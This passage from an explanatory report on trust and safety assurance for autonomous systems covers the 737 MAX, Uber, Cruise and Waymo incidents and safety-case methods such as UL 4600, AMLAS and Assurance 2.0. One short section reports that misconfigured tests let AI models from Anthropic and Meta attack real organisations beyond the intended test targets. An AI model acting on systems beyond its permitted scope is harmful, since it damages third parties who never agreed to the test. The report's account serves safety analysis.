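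A pilot who supervises other aircraft and receives a stream of recommendations faces this choice more often. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) addresses this case for fighter pilots who control uncrewed combat aircraft. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2026) looks at demanding flying tasks. When recommendations are frequent, researchers can record which correct and incorrect ones each pilot accepts, as in the example of Ann and Ben, but they can't do this for a system that acts once in a career.

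### Testing the testers

Participants in all of these experiments acted as users. The students searched for soldiers, the reservists patrolled a village, and the online volunteers escaped from a fire. None of them had to find the cause of a fault or decide whether a system was ready for use, as designers and testers do.

Results from users may not carry over to designers and certifiers. A user can sometimes check a wrong recommendation against what they can see out of the window. A certifier has to judge the system before it has operated in most of the situations it will encounter, largely from evidence that the designer has supplied. A designer may too readily believe an explanation that fits how they meant the system to work. However, designers and certifiers can usually ask for another test.

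An experiment on certifiers could use the same measure of calibration. Researchers would prepare files on several systems, some fit for use and some with a serious hidden flaw. One group of certifiers would receive the usual test results. The other would also receive information about how each system senses its surroundings, how it reaches decisions and which conditions nobody has tested. The researchers would then count how many good and bad systems each group approved and rejected. If the extra information led certifiers to approve more systems of both kinds, it would have made them more trusting but no better at telling good systems from bad ones.

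Experiments with certifiers would be hard to run on a useful scale. A user can judge 100 recommendations in an afternoon, but a certifier might need days to review one file. Suppose certifiers find a planted flaw 50 percent of the time with ordinary evidence and 80 percent with the extra information. If each certifier reviews one file, researchers need about 40 certifiers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Recruiting 80 qualified people for several days each could be harder than designing the study.

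Shared awareness would need a further test, because designers, testers and operators can each understand a system well enough for their own job and still disagree about what it will do. Researchers could ask all three groups to predict a drone's behaviour in the same 20 situations, then fly it in each one to check the predictions, since the groups might all make the same mistake. The most useful results would be the situations that one group predicted correctly and another did not, because they would show what one group knew and failed to pass on.

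*Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that much of the work on human-machine trust concerns automated systems and traditional expert systems, and notably less concerns autonomous systems or AI. The aid in the camouflage experiment gave an opinion on one slide at a time. But an autonomous vehicle can act on a long series of decisions before its user has a reason to question any of them, and by then it may be too late to reject its advice.

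## Accident investigations and what each party had not been told

After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct what each party knew about the machine from emails, test records and vehicle logs, whereas experimenters decide in advance what each volunteer will know. If investigators can establish what the designer, the regulator and the user each knew, they can ask whether passing on a particular fact would have prevented the harm. This makes accidents a hard test for the argument of Lyons and colleagues, especially because some of the people involved had reasons to withhold facts.

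### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS was ordinary automation that followed a fixed rule, and Boeing could have explained it to a pilot in a few sentences. The case is therefore useful for studying the value of sharing information without the added difficulty of a system that nobody fully understands.

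Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, it acted only in unusual high-speed turns and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took a little over nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up with a thumb switch, MCAS waited five seconds and then moved the stabiliser again, repeating this for as long as the sensor gave the false reading.

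Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots to notice the stabiliser moving and stop it. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX, federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing withheld this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines and their pilots.

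The simulator tests behind the assessment were also too easy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's testers moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that failure also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stall warning, which shakes the control column. The pilots therefore had to find the problem among several alarms that the test pilots did not face. The NTSB (2019) also told the FAA that its guidance on assumed pilot responses was inadequate, so the regulator had allowed the kind of assumption that failed.

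In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA staff who set pilot training to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, but they knew only about the first, high-speed version of the system. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Most pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

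Telling the pilots about MCAS earlier would have helped, but probably not enough. The day before that crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they followed a standard procedure by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their maintenance log entry left out the stall warning and the switches they had used, so the next crew did not have the most useful information available.

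After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing described MCAS to them. The Ethiopian pilots knew the procedure but lacked the time and strength to complete it. According to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*, they switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, so they switched the motor on again.

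Telling the regulator would probably have done more, because the FAA could have demanded a different design. If its certification staff had considered the test pilot's ten-second response together with the larger stabilizer movement and the reliance on a single sensor, they would have had a strong reason to reject the system. The version that returned to service from late 2020 compares two sensors, acts once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls, so a pilot needs to know much less to survive a fault in it.

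But the FAA did not always act on the information it had. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months after the estimate.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

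The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
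| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It had detected her walking steadily across the road for several seconds, but each new label left it with only a single position, from which it could not calculate her direction. The software was also designed on the assumption that pedestrians would cross only at crossings. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

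The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second, as designed, before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms were making the car brake hard. Designers of runtime monitors face the same trade-off between false alarms and delayed responses. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

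A rough calculation shows how much the delay raised the speed of the impact. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, or about 19 metres per second, and was 23 metres from the woman when the software identified the danger. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop. If the brakes had reached full force at once, the car would have hit her at about 15 miles per hour instead of 39. She might still have died, but her chances of survival would have been much better.

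Uber's designers knew about the one-second delay and the disabled brakes, and they relied on the operator to make up for both. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. A camera recorded where operators looked, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

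Arizona's regulators knew least, because the state did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing. The NTSB also criticised this and recommended requiring companies to submit a safety assessment. NHTSA (2020) was considering that recommendation.

Telling the operator that the software could not predict jaywalkers would probably not have saved the woman, because the operator was not watching the road. The missing information was about the operator herself. The 2017 table makes nobody responsible for monitoring the human's state, and at Uber the evidence was on video that hardly anyone watched. A regulator who had asked for a list of situations that the software did not handle would also have had good grounds to object, since people cross roads between crossings every day.

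Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of a safer car, because the engineers knew which crossing the new software had to handle. Uber would also need to show how often the new version brakes when there is no hazard, because false alarms were the reason for the delay.

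### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb. According to Cruise, the car drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

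Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here it was safe only if the software correctly determined where the car had been hit and whether the person was clear. An engineering review found that a side camera had captured part of the woman's legs, but that the software did not keep tracking them. Cruise's designers knew about the pull-over rule but apparently did not foresee this failure. Nobody was in the car, so there was no user to warn, and disclosure to a regulator on 3 October could not have helped the woman.

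What Cruise told regulators still matters because hundreds of other cars were following the same rule. Cruise staff met state and federal officials the day after the crash, when more than 100 of the company's employees already knew about the dragging. The staff intended to play a video of it in full, Fortune (2024) reports, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud and preferred to "let the video speak for itself". Two people who had seen the video told reporters that the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

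IEEE 7001 requires information to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Cruise technically disclosed the dragging where its video played perfectly, but the presentation still failed this standard because the staff didn't point it out. If they had added "the car then dragged her about 20 feet", the officials could have asked at once whether other cars would do the same. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision.

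Most of this account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did "not establish" an intention to mislead regulators. The firm also criticised Cruise for continuing to share incomplete facts after it knew they were incomplete. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a scholar of technology law, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The finding on intent also deserves caution because Cruise admitted in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

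### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but a car can break an important rule many times without hitting anyone. On undivided roads in the United States, drivers in both directions generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and wait until the bus turns off its red lights and folds away its stop sign. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses.

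Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

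The failure came from combining an old feature that had caused no known trouble with a new prediction method that was presumably better at most things. Testing each part separately can miss this kind of failure. Waymo could have caught it by rerunning simulated encounters with stopped buses after the update, provided that the simulated buses stayed long enough for the car to stop waiting.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and passed a stopped school bus, but the company linked it to the fault only later. NHTSA opened its evaluation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

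An Austin school district camera recorded a Waymo driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district wrote in a letter, quoted by Government Technology, that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo refused because it considered the software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

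At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. The car correctly stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs.

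This time the user was the remote worker, who had the authority to settle the question from another state. The NTSB has not yet explained the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the worker had a poor view, too little time or too little training, or realised that a "No" would send the car past a line of children. NHTSA had already seen that this role was important. Forty days earlier, in the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it had asked Waymo to describe the part that remote assistance plays around stopped buses.

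In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

The January case shows why that inquiry may be difficult. A violation caused by a remote worker's mistake looks the same on a bus's camera as one caused by the old prediction fault. The November software could have removed the fault described in the recall and still left children exposed to the same behaviour. A regulator therefore has to know the cause of every later violation before deciding whether the fix failed or dealt with only part of the problem.

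The parties in Austin did share information, although late. The school district told Waymo what its own cameras had recorded, and the regulator asked detailed questions. If Waymo had accepted the request to keep its cars away while buses were loading, the January car would not have been there. Those who had the information disagreed with those who could act on it about how serious it was, and more transparency would not necessarily have resolved the disagreement.

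### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's troubles on freeways followed a similar course, with several corrections and a new failure after each. The dates up to June come from another recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves how cars respond to closures. |
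| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates 3,871 cars and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction zone on US 101, south of San Francisco. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
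| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo suspends freeway rides in every city that has them. |

The missing information differed in each incident. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the road authority and its contractors knew about them in advance. A reliable feed of planned closures would probably have kept the cars out even if they misread every sign. Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify planned closures and more help from remote staff.

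In some of the Bay Area failures in May, the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In others, it put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard and steered between the cones to do so. A list of closures would help with the first fault but might not fix the second, because the software can register a closure and still give it a lower priority than something else. A third recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a problem similar to the second fault, in which cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

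Passengers sometimes understood a situation that the car handled badly. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone with his fiancée in May, describes seeing signs, lights and police in the distance and says that the car sped up. Lyons and colleagues mostly discuss information that flows from the machine to its user, but Slade needed a quick way to send information to the car.

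The DMV imposed its ban because the November incidents happened after both the earlier restriction and the corrective work. It called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo pointed out that the US 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, since a fast car among road workers is dangerous even if it hits no one.

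Seven Waymos run the same software, so one confusing arrangement of cones can confuse every car that passes until somebody intervenes, whereas seven human drivers who make the same mistake have each decided separately. The Waymo failures are not independent, although the rule of three assumes they are. Months of freeway driving without an incident might mean that the fault had gone, or only that the cars had not met another layout that confused them.

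### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics have to deal with robotaxis even though they do not design, test or use them. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and told manufacturers to find a solution (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). San Francisco crews complained of blocked routes and delayed responses (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

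After a gas explosion killed people at an apartment building in Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked the road to the site, and a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The deputy knew the road had to be clear, but the car had no passenger he could ask to move it. Sharing information would plausibly have helped, because a company can teach crews how to take control of its cars and give them a phone number that somebody answers. Such training works only if every officer who might encounter a car has received it, which is a lot to ask of a city with several robotaxi companies.

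The incident on Interstate 280 is harder to prevent in this way. The highway patrol was running a "traffic break", in which officers weave across the lanes to slow traffic so that others can clear debris. Officers had to block the Waymo with their vehicles before it stayed behind with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Patrols start such breaks at short notice, so a message to the company might arrive too late. The car has to recognise the manoeuvre as a human driver would, which is a matter of design and testing.

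When an autonomous car blocks an ambulance, the incident doesn't count towards the crash rate unless the car also hits something. The delay may harm a patient several streets away without anyone connecting the harm to the car. To judge how serious the problem is, regulators would need emergency service records showing how long each delay lasted.

### Tests of software agents that reached real organisations

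Software agents can cause harm during a test if the test is set up wrongly. In 2026 both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta disclosed that misconfigured tests had let their AI models reach real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's July disclosure concerned three organisations and tests dating back to April.

The testers had assumed that the models could reach only the test's own targets. Anyone can see whether the gate of a closed track is shut, but the boundary of a software test consists of settings, and a wrong setting may look just like a right one. Testers who believe the test is sealed have no reason to stop an attack on a fictional company, which they see as a harmless measurement of skill. A model told that everything within reach is part of the exercise has no information to distinguish a real company from a fictional one.

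The error concerned the test, not the model, so explaining the model better to its users would not have prevented this. The affected organisations presumably did not know that a test was under way. It would be useful to treat the boundary as a requirement and check before each test that traffic from inside cannot get out. An independent monitor at the boundary could then stop the test if any traffic did get out. Testers usually ask designers for this sort of evidence, but here they needed it about their own work.

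### Mechanisms, rates and hindsight

Case reports are good at showing how a system failed. They showed that a change in prediction made Waymo's cars try to get out of a school bus's way, and that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her. Crash statistics could not have shown either. A single well-documented case proves that such a failure can happen, and other companies can check their own systems for it the same day.

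A case report doesn't show how often a failure happens. To turn the 12 citations into a rate, NHTSA needed to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered, and it asked Waymo for that figure. Suppose each of the 3,067 cars encountered one stopped bus on each of the roughly 35 school days between the first citation and the last. The cars would then have passed illegally about once in 9,000 encounters. If cameras and police recorded only one violation in ten, the rate would be about one in 900. The number of encounters and the share of violations recorded are both guesses, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the estimated rate by a factor of ten.

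At the stop in Austin on 12 January, five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo, four of them before it did. That doesn't excuse the Waymo, and five drivers at one stop are too few for a comparison, but the case looks incomplete without the rate at which human drivers pass school buses. Waymo's safety board considered such rates before it decided on the recall.

Investigators study accidents but not the uneventful trips that resemble them. If users lacked an important fact in nine out of ten accidents, but also on nine out of ten safe trips, the missing fact doesn't distinguish the two and isn't strong support for transparency. The Boeing 737 MAX offers a rare comparison, because two Lion Air crews flew the same faulty aircraft on consecutive days and neither knew about MCAS. Ignorance of MCAS contributed to the crash, but it doesn't explain why only the second crew died.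 The difference may have been the extra pilot in the first crew's cockpit.

Knowing an outcome makes it look more predictable than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned the outcome of a historical episode judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware of the effect. Readers of the Tempe timeline know from the first line that the changing labels refer to a woman who is about to die. Uber's engineers had logs from many drives, in which labels probably changed all the time without consequence. An investigator deciding whether the engineers should have noticed the danger also has to know what the harmless cases looked like.

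Evidence recorded before an accident is less likely to be distorted by hindsight. The Boeing test pilot called the ten-second response catastrophic in 2012, six years before anyone died, and the Austin school district complained about Waymo's updates before the January violation. An investigator should still ask how many other warnings the company had. If Boeing's engineers had 500 open concerns in 2012 and rated this one no higher than the rest, their mistake was in how they ranked risks. That mistake would be much harder to defend if they had only five concerns.

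Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving old files to reviewers who do not know what happened next. Half of the files would come from systems that later had a serious accident and half from similar systems that did not, with names and dates removed. If reviewers flagged systems in both groups equally often, the warnings that look obvious in an accident report would be of little use in deciding which systems to stop.

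## Safety cases that bring the evidence together

Before anyone rides in a vehicle, its developers can bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares making a safety case to arguing a case in court. Most system-level standards for driverless vehicles require a safety case or something similar, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

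### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian". Evidence is a record of a measurement, observation or proof. An argument is the reasoning that justifies a larger claim from evidence or smaller claims. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold, which for a vehicle includes its operational design domain. An assumption is a claim that the developer relies on but does not support in the case.

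According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), safety engineers introduced the structured safety case in the 1970s. Each case had to explain how the design, checks and tests combined to make the system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to draw the argument as a tree. In the best-known notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom contain the evidence, called solutions. Context and assumptions go beside the goal they affect. A rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, uses much the same tree with plainer names.

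A complete case also has to give reasons to trust the evidence. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore divides the case into a primary argument, which links the evidence to the claim that the risk is low enough, and a confidence argument, which gives those reasons.

### A safety case for a campus shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle round a university campus. A very small safety case might look like this:

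| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe |
| Context | One fixed loop, in daylight, at no more than 5 metres per second |
| Sub-claim 1 | If the shuttle detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, it stops in time |
| Evidence for 1 | A proof by model checking |
| Sub-claim 2 | The shuttle detects pedestrians at 10 metres or more |
| Evidence for 2 | 6,000 simulated encounters without a miss |
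| Sub-claim 3 | An attendant on board has to intervene less than once in 1,000 miles |
| Evidence for 3 | 3,000 miles on the loop without an intervention |
| Assumption under 1 | The road surface lets the shuttle brake at 2 metres per second squared |

With a reaction time of half a second, the shuttle needs 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 metres to stop, so the proof succeeds with a small margin. By the rule of three, the simulation supports a miss rate below one in 2,000, provided the simulated encounters are realistic. The 3,000 miles are barely enough to support the claim about interventions.

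On a frosty morning the shuttle may brake at only 1 metre per second squared, which raises its stopping distance to 15 metres. As with the car on a wet road, the proof no longer applies, so sub-claim 1 loses its support. The top claim needs all three sub-claims, so it loses its support too. More simulated encounters would not restore that support, because they test the shuttle's detection, not its braking. The road record would not reveal the problem either if the attendants collected its miles in summer.

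The company can repair the branch by limiting the shuttle to 4 metres per second in frost. At that speed it stops in exactly 10 metres, and a lower limit would leave a margin. Alternatively, the company can exclude frosty mornings from the context, but then somebody has to check the road before the first trip.

The three sub-claims also have to cover every serious hazard to justify the top claim, but they leave out doors that close on a passenger's arm and standing passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby would require the developer to state this completeness as a "side-claim" and support it with its own evidence, such as a thorough hazard analysis. For Cruise's car in San Francisco, a safety case that argued only about avoiding collisions would not have addressed whether the car could safely pull over after one.

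### UL 4600's prompts for driverless products

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard that helps developers find such gaps. Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety organisation, wrote it with the company Edge Case Research. The standard lists claims and topics, called prompt elements, that developers should address, but lets them choose the tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from a draft of the standard. To support the claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably, the developer must report at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The shuttle's case covers only the misses, so a reviewer using the prompts would ask about false detections, which could make the shuttle brake hard for no reason and injure a standing passenger.

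UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. If each of ten hazards injures somebody once in ten million miles, a developer who looks at them separately might accept every one, even though together they injure somebody once in a million miles.

Other standards cover parts of the same case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, hazards from equipment that works as designed but not well enough to ISO 21448, and scenario-based evaluation to ISO 34502. UL 4600 provides the overall argument.

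*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. The standard defines a product as "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives the case's author latitude. A company could therefore choose a poor target, meet it, and have a well-argued case for a dangerous vehicle. The standard's prompts make it harder to forget a hazard, but someone else still has to judge whether the target is good enough.

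### York's guidance for learning components and whole systems

The shuttle's second sub-claim depends on a trained neural network, and a record of successful tests leaves out how the network came to work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the argument for a learned component into six stages. The University of York team provides a reusable GSN pattern for each stage, which developers fill in with their own evidence. For the shuttle, the stages might produce these questions:

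| AMLAS stage | Question for the shuttle's pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Which of the shuttle's safety requirements depend on the detector? |
| Safety requirements | What must the network output for the shuttle to meet them? |
| Data management | Do the images include wheelchair users, umbrellas and low sun? |
| Model learning | Why did the engineers choose this type of network and training method? |
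| Model verification | Does the network meet its requirements on images it has not seen? |
| Model deployment | Does it still meet them on the shuttle's own camera and computer? |

The second stage is harder than it looks. In York's example, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into a rule that the boxes the network draws round people must be no more than 10 percent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A network that drew no boxes would satisfy that rule, so the engineers also need a limit on missed pedestrians.

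AMLAS argues that the component meets the safety requirements it was given, and explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct. If the shuttle needs 15 metres to stop in frost but the detector is only required to find people reliably at 10 metres, the detector could have a perfect AMLAS case and the vehicle would still be unsafe. The guidance also focuses on networks that engineers train before use, mostly on labelled examples, rather than systems that keep learning in service.

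Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), guidance from the University of York, covers the whole system in its surroundings. York describes it as an eight-stage process that sits above AMLAS. In the shuttle's case, the frost falls under SACE because the safe detection distance depends on the road as well as the camera.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

UL 4600 and the York guidance help a developer build a complete safety case. Robin Bloomfield (City, University of London, and the safety consultancy Adelard) and John Rushby (the research institute SRI International) are more concerned that the developer will believe the case too easily. Their framework, Assurance 2.0, requires developers to search for "defeaters", reasons that a claim might be false or inadequately supported, and to record them in the case.

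An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. Suppose the company took its 3,000 clean miles from a 20,000-mile trial and left out the rest. A shuttle that needed an intervention every 1,000 miles on average would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one clean stretch that long, so the clean miles would be weaker evidence for the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of 20 interventions in the other 17,000 miles. Bloomfield and Rushby correct a similar weakness in their own example by replacing "passed *N* tests" with a statement that the system passed *N* successive tests and had no other failures.

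Safety cases also separate what the developer measured from what it wants to conclude. The shuttle company found that its shuttle missed no pedestrians in 6,000 simulated encounters, and it wants to conclude that the shuttle will detect pedestrians on the campus. The argument linking these two claims has to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

Evidence is most useful when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe several ways to measure this, including one that the statistician I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking:

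weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

Suppose a good detector has a 90 percent chance of passing the simulated tests, and a poor one has a 60 percent chance because the simulated images are unusually clear. A good detector is then 1.5 times as likely to pass as a poor one, so a pass should raise an assessor's confidence that the detector is good from 50 percent to 60 percent. If a good detector has an 80 percent chance of passing a track test in heavy rain and a poor one only 10 percent, the good one is 8 times as likely to pass, and passing that test alone would raise the assessor's confidence from 50 percent to 89 percent. Testing on more of the clear simulated images would add little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that Assurance 2.0 does not specify how much weight of evidence is enough, so practitioners have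 to set thresholds for each use.

A reviewer might object that the shuttle's camera mists up on cold mornings. Until somebody investigates, the case marks the detection claim and every claim above it as unsupported, but not as false, because the objection may be wrong. If cold-weather tests show no misting, the developer records the result and the claim stands. If the camera mists up, the company has to fit a heater or change the claim.

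If the problem is real but judged insignificant, the developer may accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults when a third might occur. Its developers should estimate the likelihood and consequences of a third fault and record their decision so that a later reviewer can challenge it.

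### The developer writes its own case

Every method so far relies on the company that wants to sell the shuttle. The company chooses the claims, collects the evidence and writes the argument, so its engineers may notice support for the case more readily than problems with it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this confirmation bias and consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but say that these reviewers usually arrive only periodically and near the end. By then, switching the shuttle to a different camera would be expensive.

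Assurance 2.0 tries to reduce the bias earlier by making the search for defeaters part of daily work. A separate team can also write a "countercase", which argues that the shuttle is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that the shuttle is safe, because one strong defeater is enough.

Independent assessors review the developer's case rather than rewrite it. They may also commission their own analyses, which Bloomfield and Rushby say could produce new evidence and change the case. This power is essential because a reviewer who reads only the submitted documents cannot find evidence that the developer left out. Boeing did not tell regulators that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, a result that was a rebutting defeater for its assumption about pilots. An assessor with access to the simulator records, or the authority to repeat the test, could have found it.

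Published performance indicators let people outside the review check some of the safety case's claims. The shuttle company could, for example, publish its interventions every month. If the true rate is one per 1,000 miles, five or more would occur in only about one in 270 months of 1,000 miles each. Five interventions in such a month would therefore be good grounds for reopening sub-claim 3. The company would need another indicator once it removed the attendant, because nobody would be on board to intervene. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is an early example of a developer publishing such data. An indicator can reveal that a claim about the rate of common events is false, but it cannot show whether the company forgot a rare hazard.

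### Why confidence doesn't add up

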